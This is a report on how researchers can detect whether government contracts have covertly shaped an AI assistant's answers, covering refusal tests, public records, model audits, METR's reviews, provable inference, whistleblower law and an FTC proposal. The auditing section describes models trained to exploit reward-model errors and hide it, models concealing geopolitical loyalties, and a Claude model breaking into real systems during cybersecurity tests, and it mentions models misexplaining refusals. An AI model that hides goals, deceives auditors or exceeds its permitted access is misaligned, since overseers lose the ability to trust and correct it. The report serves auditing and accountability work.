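Models aren't good at predicting what they will refuse. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had to write questions that it would refuse, and it produced far fewer usable ones than a method that generated questions from a few examples and then tested them.

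A model's wrong explanation for a refusal can also look like evidence of favoritism. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained some models to avoid rhetoric that "could unduly alter people's political views". A model with that training might refuse the hospital leaflet out of general caution, then tell the woman that it isn't allowed to criticize this ministry. An explanation is more useful when the model quotes an instruction and many users independently get the same words. The quoted text could be a leaked system prompt, and the researcher can test whether the assistant's behavior matches the instruction.

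### If the test finds nothing

Suppose the full test gives an effect of 1 percentage point, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.5 to 4.5. This would be good evidence against a rise of 5 points or more in refusals of these requests during these weeks. It would reassure the ministry's critics and be fair to the company, which otherwise cannot answer a suspicion based on a few screenshots.

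The test doesn't rule out a rise of 2 points. Detecting a rise that small would take about 9,700 independent answers per cell, six times as many as before. Kaplan argues that anyone who reports "no change" should also report how large a change the test could have missed. Facchini did so for nine kinds of bias and could rule out a conventionally small change in only five.

A null result also covers only what the researcher tested. If the requests were in English and the ministry's critics write in Maltese, or if the graders counted refusals and ignored weak leaflets, the assistant's behavior could have changed without affecting the result. A null result would not prove that the company has a working firewall either, because the ministry may never have asked for anything, or may plan to ask at the next renewal.

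The formula, like the firewall's test across many governments, misses a company that becomes more cautious about all governments at once. If the refusal rate rises from 14 to 30 percent for both the customer government and the comparison governments, the difference in differences is zero. The researcher should publish all four refusal rates along with the final estimate so that readers can see the rise.

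## Records, inside access and people who speak up

Even a well-designed paired test can't show why an assistant began refusing more requests for leaflets about a health ministry, or how many of the ministry's own requests the company turned down. Evidence of both is in payment records, contracts, emails, training data and staff members' memories.

### What public records can prove

The US government lists its contracts on USAspending.gov, where anyone can look up the agency, supplier, amount and dates. The dates are especially useful because researchers can use them to work out when a change in the assistant would be suspicious. But agencies often buy software through resellers, so a search for the AI company's name may miss the purchase. Defense contracts appear about 90 days late, and agencies generally don't have to report very small purchases, so a $1 license might not appear. The database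 also doesn't include terms on how the model should behave.

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for its contracts and its emails with a company. An email in which an official complained about leaflets would be better evidence of pressure than any test result. People can also request the documents that vendors give agencies under the White House memo on unbiased AI, because those are agency records. But agencies may withhold confidential business information, and in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) the Supreme Court made withholding easier by ruling that the company doesn't have to show disclosure would cause it substantial harm. The Act also doesn't cover the company's own files, and a phone call may leave no record on either side.

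A published contract would show any explicit term about the public assistant. British law now requires public bodies to publish most contracts worth more than £5 million, though they can black out commercially sensitive parts, which could include a clause on the model's behavior. Governments could reasonably keep prices and security details secret while always publishing the terms that affect answers. Even if a complete contract has no such term, the revenue could still influence the assistant in other ways.

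Google has published counts of governments' requests to remove content since 2010, sorted by country and by reason, including criticism of the government. Meta publishes similar figures for content it restricts under local law. OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of government demands for user data, which is a different subject. A report on requests to change an assistant's answers might list 14 requests from six governments in half a year: nine factual corrections, two legal orders and three complaints about tone that the company declined. The public would learn about pressure that failed, which never shows up in the answers. But the company would decide what counts as a request, and it could easily leave out informal pressure, such as a minister's remark over dinner.

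Dated behavior policies and system prompts show when the wording changed. If a company tightened its campaigning rule ten days before a ministry renewed its contract, anyone who had saved both versions could prove the timing. But the timing alone is weak evidence that the contract influenced the rule, because a company that edits its rules once a month will always have made some edit within about two weeks of any signing. The text also doesn't show changes in training or in how staff apply an old rule.

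Foreign-agent filings are unusually detailed. The US Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political or public relations work in the United States for a foreign government to file their contracts and payments with the Justice Department, which puts them online. This is how the public learned that Israel was paying Clock Tower X to influence chatbots. But the act exempts ordinary commerce, so an AI company that sells licenses to a foreign ministry probably doesn't have to register. The act also doesn't cover the US government's own payments. And in February 2025 the Justice Department said it would limit criminal charges under the act to conduct resembling traditional espionage, so agents have less reason to fear prosecution if they don't file.

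These records are most useful together. A spending entry gives the date, an email might contain the request, and a saved policy shows what the company changed. None of them would reveal that an engineer had quietly trained the model to soften criticism of the ministry.

### Searching a model for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could discover a secret goal that had been trained into a model. They first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 errors in the automated systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed error was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors and to hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited errors it had seen only in the documents, which suggests that it had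 learned the general goal of getting high scores from these systems.

Four teams who didn't know the model's goal had three days to find it. Three could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, and all three succeeded. They searched the data, tried to trick the model into revealing the goal, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The fourth team failed; it could only send the model messages, as an outside researcher would.

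With four teams, the result is suggestive at best. If access had made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was still a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The teams also knew there was something to look for, whereas an auditor of a commercial model would have to allow for the possibility that there was nothing to find.

Later experiments replaced the human teams with AI agents. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), an agent that could chat with the same model and inspect its internal features found the hidden goal in 13 percent of attempts. Combining the findings of many parallel attempts raised the success rate to 42 percent.

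*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a political case. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 hidden behaviors, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and won't admit to it when asked. An auditing agent did best with tools that only exchanged messages with the model, particularly those that used a second model to write varied prompts. Tools for looking inside the model sometimes helped, but less. Behaviors the researchers instilled through documents were easier to find than those they taught by demonstration.

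| Experiment | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing game, human teams | Model internals and training data | 3 of 3 succeeded |
| Auditing game, human team | Messages only | 0 of 1 succeeded |
| Auditing agent, same model | Messages and internal features | 13% of single attempts, 42% when combined |
| *AuditBench* agent, 56 models | Various sets of tools | Best with tools that only exchange messages |

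So access to a model's internals doesn't always help. I think training data may matter more, because it can contain a direct description of the behavior or hundreds of examples of it. The last finding from *AuditBench* is discouraging because a company that wanted gentler leaflets about a ministry would probably train on sample leaflets, which are demonstrations, rather than on documents announcing its loyalty.

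An auditor who found such a loyalty would still have to explain it. If the training data contained a set of gentle leaflets, a ministry might have requested them, or a contractor might just have happened to write politely. To tell which, the auditor would need to know who added the examples and why, which requires access to the company's records and staff as well as its model.

### What an outside reviewer saw at Anthropic

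METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has had some inside access. It studies catastrophic risks, not commercial influence, but its work shows how a private record can differ from the public one.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. They read the internal version of the August 2026 report, which Anthropic had redacted before publishing. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do more harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

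This was a fairly light review. Jurkovic and colleagues saw only the report, not the data behind it, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. They write that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

The terms have since improved. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it was giving METR what Abdullahi (2026) calls employee-level access in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. Kanehiro Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, reported that six METR staff received this access, along with company hardware and a place to work, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis.

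Anthropic can still redact evidence from outside reviews. For a separate assessment of how fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR took no payment, which avoids the conflict that auditors and rating agencies have, but it acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticized redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict check this person's work.

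One redaction shows how an accurate public statement can leave out something important. Anthropic's public report put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The factor of two mattered because it was tied to a warning threshold, and METR's reviewers thought it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

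METR negotiated the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings relied on the redacted material. METR included a similar statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Readers still can't see what was removed, but they know how much they are relying on the reviewer's word.

A review can also uncover things the company has missed. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff noticed a set that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The company then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

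Someone reviewing commercial influence would need different documents, especially the log of government requests, the contracts, the approvals for each change to the assistant, and the source of each set of training examples. Anthropic's reason for redacting would apply less to these, because knowing when a ministry complained about leaflets wouldn't help a competitor build a better model. A defense customer might still have good reasons for secrecy. The reviewer should also choose which changes to examine, because the company could otherwise provide only changes that had nothing to do with a government.

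### Proving which model is running

Even a thorough review covers only the model the reviewer saw, and the company could serve the public a different one the next day. Cryptography can close this gap. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove that this model produced a given answer.

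The company first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the model's parameters. Changing any parameter would change the code. When the model answers a question, the company also produces a proof that someone with the commitment can check. Anthropic uses a type of proof called a zkSNARK, which can convince the checker that the calculation was correct without revealing the parameters. In principle, a company could commit to its system prompt in the same way, so that anyone could confirm that the published prompt was the one in use.

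Proving an answer takes 70 to 95 times as much computation as producing it, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). A company could instead prove a random sample of answers, provided it couldn't predict which ones it would have to prove. Proving one answer in a thousand would add about 7 to 9.5 percent to its computation.

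If a company secretly used another model for 1 percent of its answers, a random check of 300 answers would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. But if it switched models only for questions about one ministry, which might account for one answer in 100,000, the same chance would require checking about 300,000 random answers. People would need far fewer checks if they asked about that ministry and demanded proof for those answers.

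Alternatively, the chip that runs the model can sign a statement of which software it has loaded. This adds little computation by comparison, but it requires people to trust the chip's maker and whoever has physical access to the machine.

Either method would strengthen the before-and-after test. If the company could prove that it used the same model and system prompt in the weeks before and after it signed with the ministry, a rise in refusals would have to come from something else, such as a filter or the search results. Neither method can show why the company chose that model. A model trained to soften criticism of the ministry would pass every check, because it would be the model the company had committed to.

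### Whether the law protects an employee who reports it

The most direct evidence of a motive usually comes from someone who was there. The public learned of HSBC's alleged pressure on the Telegraph only because Peter Oborne resigned and wrote about it. An AI company employee in the same position would have a lot to lose, since much of their pay may be in shares. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it and threatened to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. It dropped the practice after Vox reported on it.

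California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the best-known law protecting AI whistleblowers. It bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report dangers to the authorities or to managers who can act on them. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

SB 53 would almost never cover a report that government revenue had changed an assistant's answers. It protects reports of a catastrophic risk, which it defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage through a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon. It also protects reports that the company has broken the act, but the act doesn't address political slant. The anti-retaliation rule covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing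 the most serious safety incidents, which probably excludes the policy employee who knows why the campaigning rule changed.

Older and less famous laws fit better.

| Law | What the employee must be reporting | Who may receive the report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | A catastrophic risk or a violation of the act | State attorney general, federal authorities, some managers and colleagues |
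| Labor Code section 1102.5 (California) | A violation of any state or federal law or regulation | Government agencies, or people in the company who can investigate |
| Section 4712 (US federal contractors) | Gross waste, illegality or "abuse of authority" connected with a federal contract | Congress, inspectors general, contract officials, some managers |
| Whistleblower Directive (EU) | A breach of EU law in listed areas, including procurement and consumer protection | Internal channels and authorities, and in some cases the press |

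Section 4712 looks the most promising. Suppose an official at a US health department told an AI company that its contract renewal depended on softer leaflets. An employee who reported this to the department's inspector general could argue that the official had abused their authority over the contract. The law defines such abuse as an arbitrary use of power inconsistent with the agency's mission or with performing the contract. Punishing a supplier for what it tells the public plausibly qualifies. A similar law covers employees of defense contractors.

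An employee who noticed anticipatory compliance would have much less protection, because no official would have done anything and there would be no abuse of authority to report. Under section 1102.5, the employee would have to reasonably believe that the company was breaking a law, and no general American law forbids a company from making its assistant more polite about a ministry. In Europe, an employee would similarly have to identify a breach of procurement or consumer law.

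The three American laws in the table also don't protect someone who goes straight to a journalist, as Oborne in effect did. The EU's directive does, if the authorities have failed to act or there is an imminent danger to the public interest. That difference matters when the authority receiving the report is part of the government that applied the pressure.

A company can go further than the law by promising not to retaliate against anyone who reports a breach of its own firewall, whether or not the breach was illegal. A promise in employees' contracts would be stronger than one in a blog post, because a court could enforce it. Some reports would be wrong. For example, an employee might see a stricter rule and a new contract in the same month and conclude that the contract led to the rule, when the rule had been under discussion for a year. A log of requests and approvals would then help to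 clear the company.

### The FTC's proposal on undisclosed steering

An employee's position would be stronger if secretly slanting an assistant were itself illegal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, proposed something close to that in July 2026. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. The FTC reasons that AI companies market their assistants as trying to give the best available answer, so consumers reasonably expect accuracy and objectivity. In its view, a company that secretly steers its assistant toward another aim may be deceiving them.

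The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) says that a company might avoid the deception by being truthful about its model's aims. The woman who wanted the hospital leaflet would want to know if a company had softened its answers about the ministry to keep a contract. The FTC's theory could arguably cover that case, because the statement refers to steering "for various reasons".

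The FTC seems to have had other cases in mind. Its announcement (FTC, 2026) focuses on "undisclosed ideological objectives" and names Colorado's AI law as one that appears to push companies toward them. In December 2025, President Trump had ordered the agency to explain how Section 5 applies to state laws that require changes to models' truthful outputs. Chairman Andrew Ferguson said public comments would help the FTC write a final policy that advances Trump's goal of American dominance in AI.

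Both FTC commissioners voted to seek comments on the proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and the comment period closed on July 31. On August 31 the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the statement as a proposal, and none of the later coverage used here reports a final version. Even a final version would not be a binding rule. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says policy statements are normally the least binding form of agency guidance, but it still advises clients to review their AI tools and disclosures. A company that follows this advice is changing its behavior before any court has accepted the FTC's theory.

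Critics mainly object that the proposal is itself government pressure on what assistants say, an argument Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF (2026) make in their joint comments. They say the FTC would have to judge which answers were accurate, including on disputed political questions, to decide whether a company had suppressed accuracy. They compare this to an agency telling newspapers that readers expect the truth, so any paper with an undisclosed ideology must change its editing or print a disclaimer.

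They also say that the proposal takes sides. Its examples of suppressed accuracy include a developer that corrects for "historical injustices" and one that pursues "so-called 'equity,'" but no company that flatters the administration. A future commission could use the same power to decide that a model was deceiving people about climate science or vaccines, and the three groups say they would oppose that too. Because the standard is vague, a cautious company would go further than the FTC could lawfully require, which is a form of anticipatory compliance.

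The FTC can answer that it isn't prescribing any viewpoint, since a company could keep its model as it is and tell people about it. That answer is weaker because the agency hasn't said how much disclosure is enough. The proposal asks for more prominent disclosures the further a model departs from what users expect, and the FTC would judge afterward whether a company had met that standard. The groups add that a company would have to describe its own values as a departure from accuracy, though it may sincerely disagree with that description.

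There is also little evidence of the harm. In *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, Fentonmiller (2026) objects that the FTC doesn't identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF note that the FTC cites no survey of what users expect, and that companies advertise quite different things. For example, xAI has marketed Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers", while Anthropic has described Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure".

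The choice of enforcer is an even bigger weakness when the concern is government revenue. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, and the proposal came out of a presidential order. As with GSA's draft ban on partisan judgments, the enforcer would have little reason to punish a company for flattering the administration, and more reason to pursue one whose assistant wrote sharply worded leaflets, if it could describe the wording as ideological.

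The critics would rather have companies disclose facts. They suggest requiring companies to publish model cards with standard technical information, and perhaps their system prompts, which already exist and don't require a company to confess to anything. They cite a 2026 study in which 89 percent of participants supported some disclosure of system prompts. Publishing the prompts would expose an instruction to defend a ministry, but not a habit the model learned in training.

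They also accept that the FTC may act against a company that makes a specific false claim about its product, as it has over claims that a chatbot could replace a lawyer and that a tool could accurately detect AI-written text. If OpenAI slanted ChatGPT's system messages to keep a contract, despite its promise not to compromise objectivity that way, the FTC or a state attorney general could treat it as an ordinary case of deception, without having to decide what a fair leaflet about a hospital would say. An employee in California who reported the broken promise to either of them would also have a good argument that section 1102.5 protected the report. A company that wants people to trust its firewall could therefore describe it publicly and specifically, because secretly ignoring the firewall would then risk legal trouble.
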